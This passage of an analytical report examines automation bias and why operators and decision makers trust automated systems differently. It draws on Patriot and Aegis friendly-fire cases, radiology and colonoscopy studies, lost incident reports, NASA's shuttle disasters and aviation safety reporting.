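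An Army board recommended reprimanding this officer. Hawley thought that was unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes a culture that emphasized "trusting the system without question". Tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify what it detected, but training did not cover this. Crews practiced fixed routines, and because they were good at these routines, they came to believe they were ready for combat. The Army also put inexperienced people in key positions. British investigators similarly described the crew that shot down the Tornado as inexperienced and "heavily reliant on technology" (The Register, 2004).

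Leaders had the same faith in the system. Hawley says that the Army came home from the 1991 war "very full of itself" about Patriot, then cut training and staffed crews with less experienced people. In 1992, he warned in a paper that using automatic mode would lead to trouble, but the warning had no effect. After the shootings, one of the Army's investigators told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. This account is Hawley's own and favors him, and the paper wasn't published until 2005. But the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, also found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

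The Patriot case does not divide into operators who doubted the system and leaders who believed in it. Some of the best-founded doubts came from pilots, who feared flying near Patriot batteries because the radars so often locked on to their planes. *Machine Failing* reports that Patriot operators also knew about most of the problems with identifying friendly aircraft, but Hawley says they believed the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. Both accounts can be true, since failing to recognize a friendly plane is a different fault from mistaking a plane for a missile.

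### Why a good classifier can give bad alerts

Patriot crews would have found it hard to judge the system's alerts even if they had known how often it misclassified aircraft. The Defense Science Board counted nine enemy ballistic missiles during the 30 days of fighting, among about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. If Patriot had mistaken just one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alerts alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alerts would have been wrong. An operator who had practiced mainly for heavy missile attacks would have expected most alerts to be real.

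American crews fired on nine missiles and two friendly aircraft. The board judged that they had stopped eight of the missiles and probably the ninth. A more skeptical crew might have spared both aircraft but let a missile through, and one missile had killed 28 people at Dhahran in 1991. So it isn't obvious that crews should have trusted Patriot less in general. They needed to know which alerts to doubt, but they hadn't been trained to do that and had little time.

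### What the Vincennes crew got wrong

The US Navy has a similar system, Aegis, which defends ships against aircraft and missiles. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares how the Army uses Patriot with how the Navy uses Aegis. Both systems can fire without a person's approval. But Army guidance from 2002 made automatic mode the default for Patriot, while the Navy has several trained sailors help identify each aircraft, even when Aegis could do it alone. A Navy manual from 1991 warns that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft may not work properly.

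Relying more on people did not prevent disaster. On July 3, 1988, the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off nearby. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter diving toward them and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing. Kahn and colleagues present the case as a failure to trust accurate system data. However, the manual they cite for the Navy's skepticism dates from three years after the shooting, so it may partly reflect lessons from it.

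Kahn and colleagues also write that Aegis had identified the plane as civilian. According to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Aegis was never supposed to identify types of aircraft. It supplied accurate data, including the altitude, and people had to identify the plane from that data.

The investigation describes how the wrong altitude reached the captain. A sailor kept announcing that the plane was descending, although his own display should have shown it climbing. The officer in charge of air defense passed this on without glancing at the display in front of him, because he had worked with these sailors and thought them reliable. The captain was busy with the gunboats and relied on that officer. The large screens they shared could not show altitude in real time.

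Investigators thought that stress had led the sailor to see what he expected to see. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a history published by the Navy, gives another explanation. The computer had changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to an American jet that was descending toward a distant aircraft carrier. When the captain asked about the old number, he got accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner. Neither account has anyone reading the correct altitude and deciding that the computer was wrong. Describing the shooting as algorithm aversion is therefore misleading, because the crew trusted one another, and perhaps a track number, too much.

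It isn't clear how much the altitude mattered, either. The general in charge of US forces in the region thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the report probably wasn't decisive, since the plane was heading toward the ship and not answering warnings.

Commander David Carlson, on the nearby frigate USS Sides, saw on his own, less advanced radar that the plane was climbing and correctly concluded that it was an airliner. He did not tell the Vincennes because he assumed that Aegis gave its crew a better picture than he had. He overestimated what a crew could do with a system on someone else's ship, which is close to what Collins meant by distance lending enchantment.

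Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither service's approach is safe from accidents. A few shootings in two different wars can't show which approach is safer.

### How long use can make people less careful

*What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people fell for automation bias significantly more often when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Accurate systems also give people fewer errors to miss, so this doesn't mean they are worse. But an operator with years of experience on a reliable system may have had almost no practice at catching its mistakes.

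Hawley similarly warns that long periods without trouble make operators complacent. The general who asked him to study the Patriot shootings described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Operators can also lose skills. The Army admitted in a briefing that Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly for ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied" (Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003)).

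Decision makers who try a system can become complacent too. In 2016, Tesla's president, Jon McNeill, tested the company's Autopilot driving system. Kahn and colleagues quote an email in which he admitted getting so comfortable with it that he drove past exits while absorbed in emails and calls. Within weeks, a driver who had been watching a movie died when Autopilot failed to detect a white trailer against a bright sky. McNeill had found Autopilot pleasant to use when it worked, but he hadn't learned from his test when it would fail.

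### Radiologists and wrong advice

Studies of radiologists help separate experience at a task from experience with a machine. The review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment in which people read mammograms with a computer's suggestions, some deliberately wrong. When the suggestions were right, accuracy was about 80 percent. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine people read brain scans with and without AI, which sometimes marked a dangerous bulge in a blood vessel where there was none. The table shows how wrong suggestions affected people with different amounts of experience reading scans.

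| Readers | Accuracy on mammograms with a wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated normal without AI | Same scans rated normal with a false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 60% | 47% |
| Very experienced | 45.5% | 63% | 63% |

Experience at reading scans clearly helped, but wrong suggestions still misled experts reading mammograms. The harm may be smaller than the figures suggest, because they compare results after wrong suggestions with results after right ones and don't show how well people read mammograms unaided. The brain scan study was small, with 30 ratings in each cell of the table.

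Experience with AI may not help in the same way. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study of mammography, radiologists made about as many errors whether they had used AI tools a lot or a little, though a pilot study could easily miss a real difference. If the pattern holds, radiologists' ability to judge AI well comes from knowing what cancer looks like rather than from years of using the software.

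Warnings don't reliably help either. Clinicians in another experiment followed wrong advice about chest X-rays even when the researchers had told them the system was unreliable. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which wrong advice misled doctors who had been trained in AI.

Doctors can also trust AI too little. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors worked through written cases with or without hands-on access to GPT-4, a chatbot model now several generations old. They scored 76 percent with it and 74 percent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

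### Do doctors lose skill after using AI?

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Sánchez describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of clinics that began using such AI routinely. When doctors worked without the AI, they found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced it and 22.4 percent afterward.

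If AI caused that drop, doctors had become worse at checking the machine as well as at working without it. But the study compared colonoscopies from before and after the change, and did not randomly assign any doctors to go without AI. The patients may have differed, or something else at the clinics may have changed at the same time. Sánchez treats the result as a reason for further research, not as proof.

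A later study found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more in 28.3 percent of colonoscopies before they used AI and in 27.2 percent afterward. The rate for less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 to 36.3 percent, but the improvement disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each colonoscopy.

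This counts against a large loss of skill, but not against a moderate one. The results for experienced doctors fit anything from a fall to about 23 percent to a rise to about 31 percent. The Norwegian study also did not count polyps smaller than 5 millimeters, so doctors could have become worse at spotting these without the results showing it. This matters because small growths accounted for much of what AI helped doctors find in one of the trials that Sánchez reviews. Most of the doctors did only about 100 colonoscopies or fewer with AI, and years of daily use might have a different effect.

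### What operators know and what records show

Operators have an advantage when judging a system depends on knowing the conditions in which it is used. In the mid-1970s, Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company developing Aegis, wanted its display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He had served in the Vietnam War on ships with earlier versions of such equipment, and *Machine Failing* reports that he recalls screaming at his boss about the display. The company left the indicator out, so sailors had to work out the answer during combat by comparing altitudes from different moments. After the Vincennes shot down the airliner, Admiral Crowe recommended looking into a similar display. Jaffe knew from experience what information a crew would need in a hurry, which a test of the radar's accuracy would not have revealed.

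People are also supposed to handle cases too unusual or ambiguous for the software. Hawley calls Patriot's software "brittle" in such cases and says operators can make up for this only if they have enough time and expertise. Years in the job don't guarantee expertise. When tests of Patriot upgrades departed from the script, crews still made the kinds of mistakes they had made in 2003. Hawley thinks they need training on difficult cases that show them when to trust the system and when to look more closely. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public with only a few practice rounds, which also suggests that how people learn matters more than how long they have used a particular machine.

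In some routine tasks, even experts should leave the system alone. Navy pilots keep their hands off the controls when a catapult launches an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier, because the computer sets the plane's angle more reliably than they can. Kahn (2025) explains in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that manual corrections make a crash more likely. In this case, the record of many launches is a better guide than a pilot's feel for the aircraft.

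Decision makers are better placed to judge anything that depends on such records, including how often a system fails overall and whether people work faster with it. The programmers who thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down could not have discovered the slowdown from their own work. But access to records helps only people who use them. Exercises before 2003 had already shown that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft worked badly, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had pushed hard enough to fix it.

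Commanders and executives are also usually the right people to decide how much worse one kind of error is than another, because they answer for both. A battery commander can't decide this alone if it depends on how many friendly planes other units are flying and what the enemy's missiles may carry. But commanders who weigh the errors correctly could still choose the wrong rules for firing if they don't know how often crews catch the system's mistakes in the minute available.

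## Why do operators and decision makers see different risks?

Operators and decision makers seem to see different risks mainly because they have different evidence. Reports of problems get lost on their way up an organization, and people who learn about a risk from experience judge it differently from people who read the odds. Money, danger, blame and professional interests probably matter too, but most of the evidence that they do comes from individual cases. The theory that people think more abstractly about distant things has done badly in recent tests.

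None of the research behind these explanations compared operators and decision makers judging the same autonomous system. But the explanations differ on which group should be more confident, so they can be checked against cases where operators trust a system more than their leaders do.

| Explanation | Who should be more confident | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lost information | Decision makers | Measured in hospitals and offices, but not for autonomous systems |
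| Sampling | Decision makers if failures are common, operators if they are rare | Shown in experiments with gambles |
| Incentives and commitment | Whoever gains from believing in the system | Inferred from cases |
| Harm and blame | Whoever has less to lose by relying on the system | Mostly inferred |
| Psychological distance | Decision makers | Large experiments found little or no effect |
| Jobs and professional standing | Decision makers, if the system threatens operators' work | Mostly inferred |

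### How reports get lost

Suppose 100 operators each use a system 5,000 times a year, and it fails once in 1,000 uses. Each operator sees about five failures a year, or 500 in total. If operators report a tenth of them, managers receive 50 reports. If each of three layers of management passes on half of what it receives, about six reports reach the top. Leaders who know that people used the system 500,000 times will calculate a failure rate of about 1 in 80,000.

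Nobody in this example has to lie. The missing reports make the system look ten times as safe as it is, and the three layers multiply that by eight. It would take six or seven such layers to match the thousandfold gap that Feynman found at NASA. If lost reports are the explanation, leaders should nearly always be the more confident group, and the gap should be wider in organizations with more layers and shrink when leaders see the original records.

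A reporting rate of one tenth is realistic, at least in hospitals. In *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) identified cases in which care had harmed Medicare patients. The hospitals' incident reports covered an estimated 14 percent of those cases.

A later review, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, also counted cases that hospitals had found in other ways, such as by checking medical records. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals captured 94 of 266 cases (35 percent) and missed 49 percent, while the rest were unclear. Hospitals were no more likely to have recorded severe harm than temporary harm, so leaders can't assume they will hear about even the worst failures.

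More information disappeared at later stages. The inspector general had enough detail about 48 of the captured cases to tell what happened next. Hospitals had investigated 17 of them, and 11 investigations led to improvements. Hospitals had to report 15 of the 94 captured cases to outside authorities but reported only five (HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*).

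The main reason hospital administrators gave for missing incident reports was that staff did not think they had to report the events, not that they were afraid to. This accounted for 61 percent of all cases in the first review. Another 25 percent were of a kind that staff usually reported but hadn't this time. Administrators may prefer this explanation to admitting that their staff are afraid, but it suggests that a lot of information is lost before anyone decides whether to speak up.

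### Why people keep quiet

Fear explains some employees' silence. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees who were also part-time MBA students. Thirty-four had at some point felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason was fear of being seen negatively, for example as a troublemaker.

This doesn't show what share of concerns go unreported, since one incident in a whole job was enough to count. People who volunteered for a study about speaking up may also have had more to say about it. But some interviewees said they could discuss problems with a particular task but not with the organization in general. An operator might similarly find it easier to report a broken sensor than to say the company should never have bought the machine.

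People dislike giving bad news even when they have little to lose. *It’s More Than Self-Presentation* reports an experiment in which 309 participants were most reluctant to pass on a message when it was bad news, whether the recipient contacted them in person, by text or by email. They seemed to worry more about upsetting the recipient than about how they themselves would look.

Hierarchy probably makes this worse. Milliken and colleagues review older studies in which subordinates played down negative information when reporting to superiors. Three studies by Morrison, See and Pan, including a laboratory experiment and a survey of healthcare workers, link silence to feeling powerless (NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up*). *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm* (Reitzig and Maciejovsky, 2015) provides the best evidence about the number of layers. It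 found that middle managers' ideas were less likely to reach their superiors as hierarchy increased. However, those were ideas for helping the company, and reports of failures might not follow the same pattern.

### When engineers accept the problem too

The worked example assumes that the people at the bottom recognize a failure when they see one. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied both space shuttle disasters, found that at NASA they often did not. She summarizes the research in a chapter of *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (NASA, 2006).

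Challenger broke apart because hot gas escaped through the O-rings, rubber seals between the segments of its booster rockets. Columbia was lost in 2003 after insulating foam from the fuel tank hit its wing. The original design allowed neither seal damage nor loose foam. But each time the shuttle came home after one of these problems, engineers and managers examined the problem and decided that the shuttle was safe to fly again. Each decision became a precedent for the next. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance.

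The engineers had reasons for their decisions. Sometimes a flight with a damaged seal was followed by one without, so they thought they had fixed the problem. Other incidents looked like flukes. Foam strikes happened so often that they came to seem routine, and NASA had classed the resulting damage as a maintenance problem from the start.

Vaughan calls it "structural secrecy" when an organization's structure hides a danger from people who might have stopped it. Before each launch, NASA held a four-level review in which reviewers were supposed to challenge the engineers' assessments. But the reviewers depended on those same engineers for information and analysis, and the engineers passed up their conclusion that the problem was acceptable. NASA's safety staff didn't hear about a problem unless engineers had defined it as serious.

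If managers filter out bad news, operators will be worried and leaders confident. But if the people closest to the problem have stopped regarding it as one, both groups will be confident, and a survey will find no gap. Both happened at NASA. Engineers had accepted damaged seals for years, but the night before Challenger's launch, some of them advised against flying in unusually cold weather. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they wanted a temperature of at least 53°F, and it was 36°F at liftoff.

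Organizations can also lose information about why a system works. If nurses quietly make up for an alarm's faults, there may be no failure to report.

### What each group gets to see

Even if every report reached the top, operators and leaders would still see different samples of a system's behavior. Operators see everyday failures and the work of fixing them, while leaders see demonstrations and averages, both of which can mislead. A system that fails on average once in 20 uses has a 36 percent chance of completing a 20-use demonstration without a failure, even if the seller hasn't chosen easy conditions.

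An average failure rate can hide a serious local problem. In the worked example, the system fails once in 1,000 uses overall. Each of the 100 operators could see five failures a year, or ten operators, perhaps at a site with bad weather or old equipment, could see 50 each while the other 90 see none. In the second case, those ten operators would be right to think the system is terrible, even though the average is accurate.

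Leaders are better placed than operators to learn about very rare failures, provided their records are complete. Suppose a different fault occurs once in a million uses. An operator who uses the system 5,000 times a year would meet it about once in 200 years, so most would retire without seeing it. Across all 100 operators, it would happen about every two years, so anyone with the pooled records could learn about it. But if only one failure in 80 reached leaders, as in the first example, they would hear about this fault about once in 160 years, almost as rarely as a single operator would meet it.

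Sampling should therefore make operators more worried than leaders about common failures and less worried about rare ones. Operators should disagree with one another about failures that are neither common nor rare. If a system fails once in 5,000 uses, about 37 of the 100 operators will see no failures in a given year by chance.

Experiments with gambles support the second part of this prediction. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, by Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, combined data on more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. Some people read the odds of two gambles, while others learned about them by drawing sample outcomes from each, usually as many times as they liked, before making a choice that counted.

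In one of the early experiments, people chose between a certain loss of 3 and a 10 percent chance of losing 32. Of those who read the odds, 36 percent took the risk, compared with 72 percent of those who learned from experience. Across the studies, people who learned from experience tended to choose as if rare outcomes mattered less. The two groups' choices differed by 9.7 percentage points on average, and by about 20 points when one option was risky and the other safe. When both options were risky, the difference was much smaller or nearly disappeared, depending on how the researchers measured it.

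The biggest cause was that people stopped drawing too soon. They typically drew about 20 times, and in 36 percent of cases at least one possible outcome never came up. Wulff and colleagues still found some difference in experiments that had almost eliminated this problem, so people may also give rare events less weight when they learn about them from experience.

People in these experiments saw the result of every draw, while a nurse may never find out that an alarm missed a patient. Unlike the participants, operators also hear about rare accidents from colleagues and in training, which should make them more careful than their own experience would. So the experiments show that sampling can change people's choices, but not how much of the disagreement between operators and decision makers it explains.

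### Schedules, budgets and purchases

People who have to meet a deadline or defend a budget have a reason to believe a system works. NASA needed to keep to its launch schedule to secure money from Congress, and Vaughan argues that this pressure affected how managers responded to engineers. The manager of Challenger's boosters and the head of Columbia's mission management team were each responsible for schedule and safety. A minimum temperature for launches would have threatened the whole schedule. Getting satellite pictures of Columbia's wing would have prolonged the flight and probably delayed an important later one.

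Neither manager seems to have knowingly risked the crew's lives. Vaughan began the Challenger research expecting to find "amoral, calculating managers" but found "something completely different" in the records. The managers believed the mission was safe and were trying to avoid delays to later flights. They also reversed the usual burden of proof by requiring engineers to show that flying was unsafe, rather than that it was safe. An incentive can therefore change how much evidence people demand without making them dishonest.

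A decision maker who has bought a system may have a similar reason to defend it, because its failure would make the purchase look foolish. If so, buyers should become more confident after signing the contract, before learning anything new about the system, and should be more confident than successors who inherit it. None of the surveys of executives, officers and officials in earlier sections tested this by questioning the same people before and after a purchase. Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 war would have impressed even people who hadn't bought it, so the Army's faith in it afterward isn't clear evidence of this effect.

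### Who gets hurt and who gets blamed

Two people can agree about how often a system fails and still disagree about whether to rely on it. Suppose both think it fails once in 1,000 uses. For an operator who could be injured, a failure might be 5,000 times as bad as a success is good. For an official who would only have to explain the failure in a meeting, it might be 200 times as bad. The operator should then refuse to rely on the system, and the official should accept it. Different stakes therefore predict a gap in trust, meaning willingness to rely on the system, but not in confidence that it will work.

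Some evidence fits this explanation. The test pilots of the optionally piloted airplane needed more trust in its software during takeoff and landing than during cruise, and air controllers preferred crewed aircraft when troops were in the most danger. Both groups applied a stricter standard when the danger was greater. But no one has compared people who would be hurt by a particular system with people who would be safe but know the system equally well.

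Fear of blame could make operators more or less likely to follow a system's warnings. A doctor who has to answer for unnecessary treatment has a reason to doubt an alarm. But a doctor may be in more trouble for ignoring a correct alarm than for following a false one, and so might obey an alarm without believing it. In that case, counting how often doctors follow alarms would overstate how much they trust them.

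### Do people think more abstractly about distant things?

According to construal level theory, which is influential in psychology, people think more abstractly about things that are further away in time or space, less likely to happen, or connected with people less like themselves. A person might think about love when a friend's wedding is a year away, and about what to wear when it is the next day. In the same way, a distant official would think about what a weapon is for, while its crew would think about charging the batteries. This could make the official more confident in the weapon, even with perfect information and nothing to gain.

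The theory's central claim has done badly in large tests. In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (2025), Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues tested it with 11,775 people at 78 laboratories. They randomly assigned people to consider something near or distant, then asked them to choose between concrete and abstract descriptions of actions. For example, someone can describe locking a door as turning a key or as keeping a house safe.

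In an original experiment on distance in time, the typical person in the distant group gave more abstract answers than about 82 percent of the near group. In the new version, the figure was about 53 percent, where 50 would mean no difference. The effects of distance in space and of likelihood were even smaller. Thinking about a less similar person made answers more concrete, contrary to the prediction, but this effect disappeared when the researchers controlled for how pleasant the descriptions sounded.

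Defenders of the theory replied in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* that many participants were inattentive or not working in their native language, and that some of the attempts to make things seem distant were weak or confusing. They found an effect of distance in time both when they reanalyzed some of the data and when they ran a new study. But a separate project repeated 20 published studies of the theory with larger samples, and 19 failed to replicate (SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025)).

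If the theory's defenders are right about time, it might still apply to an official who orders a weapon for delivery in ten years. It would give less reason to expect abstract thinking from a hospital executive two floors above a ward where the alarm is already in use. Calderon and colleagues tested mostly young adults and did not measure trust or decisions, so their results don't rule out every effect of distance. But lost reports and sampling can explain distant people's greater confidence without the theory, and the evidence for those explanations is better.

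### Operators' jobs and professional standing

Operators also have a reason to emphasize a system's faults if it could replace them or make their skills less valuable. If this motive influences their objections, they should object less once their jobs are secure, and more strongly when asked whether to adopt a system than when asked how often it fails.

The evidence is thin. The survey of airline pilots found no clear link between job insecurity and opposition to smaller crews, but it was too small to rule one out. Professional status may also matter, separately from pay. Some of the Duke doctors' suspicion of the sepsis alarm may have come from having to take direction from nurses, though it may equally have come from getting a score that nobody could explain.

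A professional stake in AI agents can also make operators more enthusiastic about them. An engineer who has become the office expert on agents has a reason to think well of them, and so does a manager who bought them.

### Why operators are sometimes the more confident group

Lost reports usually make leaders too confident, so they are a poor explanation for these reversed cases. The one exception is that leaders who hear about six failures but don't know that people used the system 500,000 times may think it is much worse than it is. This could happen wherever staff report failures and nobody counts successes.

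Sampling is a better explanation when operators rarely see the failures that matter. Navy SEALs in Anbar, for example, got little feedback when they captured the wrong man. Sampling might also explain why senior officers, who had probably seen more equipment fail, trusted hypothetical AI weapons less than cadets did.

Fighter pilots might want Auto-GCAS more than an official does because they are the ones who could die without it. Lost reports and distance from use don't easily explain why executives who use AI themselves are enthusiastic about it, at least for the tasks they do with it. Their incentives might explain it, because they can gain from lower staffing costs that their employees have reason to fear.

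Officials at Anthropic rated a model as less capable than a few engineers did. The officials' access to pooled records and their incentives explain the difference equally well. To separate the two explanations, Anthropic could give the same records to outsiders with no stake in the answer. If they also gave the model a low rating, the officials' incentives would be a less likely explanation.

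## How can organizations get operators' knowledge to decision makers?

Organizations can protect people who report problems, send observers to watch ordinary work, and have real users test a system before buying it. These methods do little good unless someone has to act on the findings, and the evidence for most of them is weaker than their popularity suggests. In a randomized trial, American hospital executives visited wards to ask about problems, and nurses ended up slightly less convinced that things were improving.

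### What happens to a report about a near miss

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early while approaching Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. A United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake in October. The pilots told United, but the company had no way to share the warning with other airlines, according to NASA (2021). In May 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a national reporting program, which became the NASA-run Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1976.

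Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics, drone crews and others can send reports to ASRS. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* gives a total of 106,087 reports for 2023, or 408 per working day. Two analysts read each report within five working days and decide what to do with it. The analysts are mostly experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. They group reports of the same event and sometimes phone the reporter to clarify something, which they can do because the report still has the person's name on it.

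The reporter's name is on a strip at the top of the form. After the analysis, NASA returns the strip to the reporter as proof of filing, deletes its own copy of the personal details and destroys the original report. Reports that the analysts consider worth a full analysis go, without names, into a database that anyone can search. For the rest, NASA keeps only a broad category.

Analysts who spot a hazard can send an alert, with identifying details removed, to whoever can fix it, such as an airport, a manufacturer or the FAA. They issue a bulletin for urgent hazards and a "For Your Information" notice for less urgent ones. NASA also discusses some alerts with the FAA in a monthly teleconference. From 2014 to 2023, NASA sent about one alert for every 600 reports it received.

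Reporters also get some protection from punishment. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, it can still record it, but it won't fine the reporter or suspend their license. This applies only if the violation was accidental and didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The reporter must also have had no violation on record for five years and have filed within ten days. Confidentiality is limited too. Under the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, an earlier version of the rules, NASA passed on reports of crimes and accidents with the names still attached.

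People also file reports for reasons other than immunity. About 42 percent of reports involve no broken rules, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots.

### Why NASA runs it and the FAA doesn't

A pilot who has broken a rule has a reason not to confess to the FAA, which enforces it. NASA, which doesn't regulate pilots, therefore reads the reports and removes the names before passing anything on. The FAA pays for the reporting system and grants the immunity (FAA Safety Briefing (2010)).

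The drawback is that NASA can ask for fixes but can't require them. Sometimes asking works. General Aviation News (2019) describes an alert that led Salt Lake City's airport to discover that some of its documents left out an island between taxiways. After another alert, Los Angeles International Airport agreed to repaint and move a marking that pilots might miss in bad weather. These are success stories, so they don't show what share of alerts lead to a change.

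Reports about automation can also have little effect after they arrive. In November 2018, shortly after the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, an airline captain complained to ASRS that the plane's flight manual was "almost criminally insufficient" on its automated systems. The FAA already knew about the system involved in the crash and had issued emergency instructions for pilots, so it didn't need the captain's report to learn of the problem. The report put an operator's doubts on record, but nobody had to answer them before the plane could keep flying. Regulators grounded it in March 2019, after a second crash.

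Decision makers also can't use the database to work out how often a system fails. If reports about an autopilot double, the autopilot may have gotten worse, or pilots may have become more willing to report problems. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an undated reference article, criticizes people for treating counts of these reports as valid statistics.

### Watching ordinary flights

Pilots can't report mistakes they didn't notice, and they rarely report ones they fixed in a few seconds. Some airlines therefore put trained observers in the cockpit's spare seat on normal flights. Researchers at the University of Texas developed this method, the line operations safety audit, with airlines in the 1990s, and the UN's aviation agency published a guide to it in 2002.

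The observer writes down anything that makes the flight harder, such as bad weather or a confusing instruction, along with the crew's errors and how the crew dealt with them. For instance, one pilot might enter the wrong altitude into the autopilot and the other might confirm it without looking. If one of them catches the error a minute later, the flight lands safely and nobody files a report. An airline that sees this on one flight in ten learns something about its automation that its accident record and pilots' reports would not have shown.

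Crews can turn an observer away, observers don't record names, and the airline normally agrees with its pilots in advance not to discipline anyone over what the observers see. Pilots may still fly more carefully when they are being watched, so the error counts are probably too low.

Continental Airlines ran an audit in 1996, changed its training and ran another in 2000. It reported far fewer unstable approaches, in which a plane is too fast, too high or otherwise badly set up to land. This is better evidence than a few success stories, but there was no comparison airline, so other changes over those four years could explain the drop.

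The same approach could work for a sepsis alarm. An observer on a ward could count how many alerts nurses silence without checking the patient, something few nurses would report in a survey. The researchers who watched radiologists ignore their AI or accept its output without question did much the same, but for a study rather than for the hospital's managers.

### When a ward with more errors is the better ward

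Hospitals lose most reports before they reach a manager, and organizational researcher Amy Edmondson showed why a low count can be a bad sign. In a 1996 study, she expected well-led nursing teams to make fewer drug errors. Staff in eight units at two hospitals answered questions about their teams and managers. Edmondson compared their answers with the number of drug errors researchers had detected in each unit and found that the better-led units had more detected errors.

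The most likely explanation is that staff in those units were more willing to talk about errors. A second researcher, who didn't know the error rates, observed the units, interviewed staff and ranked the units by how open they were. That ranking closely matched the ranking by detected errors. In the least open units, nurses were afraid of blame.

Eight units is a small sample, and nobody knew how many errors each had made, so other explanations are possible. But error reports could plausibly mislead executives in this way. Suppose one ward makes 20 errors and reports 15 of them, while another makes 40 and reports four. An executive who sees only the reports will praise the second ward, and one who pays bonuses for low numbers will soon lead the first ward to report fewer of its errors too.

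Silence from operators shouldn't increase a decision maker's confidence in an AI system much. If the nurses on a ward never complain about its alarm, the alarm may be good, or they may have stopped listening to it. The decision maker can find out by comparing complaints with the alarm's own records. If nurses respond to one alert in ten and nobody has complained, the lack of complaints is better evidence that they have stopped listening than that the alarm is good.

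### Executives who visited the wards

One option is for executives to observe the work themselves. Hospitals in the United States and Britain widely adopted this practice after one health system reported success with it. In *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around*, Tucker and Singer (2013) tested it on hospitals that had not chosen it. They randomly selected 24 hospitals from a random sample of 92 in the United States to run an 18-month program, and 20 completed it.

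In each area, such as an emergency department, senior managers watched staff at work for 30 minutes to two hours. In about half of the areas, they also held an open meeting about safety. They then met the area's manager and some of the staff to decide which problems to fix and who would fix them. Before and after the program, nurses rated on a scale of 1 to 5 whether quality and safety were improving.

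The average rating fell from 3.78 to 3.69 in the areas with visits and stayed at 3.8 in similar areas at hospitals without the program. After adjusting for differences such as hospital size, Tucker and Singer estimated that the program lowered ratings by 0.17 points, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to a third of a point. The hospitals refused to share their incident records, so the result doesn't show that patients were less safe.

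The managers turned up and heard about problems. On average, each area listed 19 problems and acted on 11. The outcome seems to have depended on what happened after managers heard about them.

| What the area did | Relationship with nurses' ratings |
|---|---|
| Solved mostly problems that were easy to fix | Ratings improved more |
| Made senior managers responsible for more of the problems | Ratings improved more |
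| Solved more of the problems it had scored as most serious | No detectable difference |
| Had more visits | If anything, ratings improved less |

At one of the most improved hospitals, executives saw that the medication room was too small for two nurses to prepare drugs at the same time, so the hospital moved it to a bigger room. At one of the worst, emergency department staff spent their whole safety meeting ranking problems and didn't get to solving any. A safety officer at another hospital said that when staff become more aware of problems and see no solutions, "it becomes a bone of contention".

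These conditions are less certain than the average result, because Tucker and Singer didn't randomize them. Good managers may both take responsibility for problems and run happier wards. The finding about easy problems rests on only 24 areas in eight hospitals. The article also seems to overstate both effects. It equates a full point of improvement with an increase of 27 percentage points in the share of solved problems that were easy, but its equation appears to give a full point only when that share rises from 0 to 100 percent. An increase of 27 percentage points would then correspond to about a quarter of a point.

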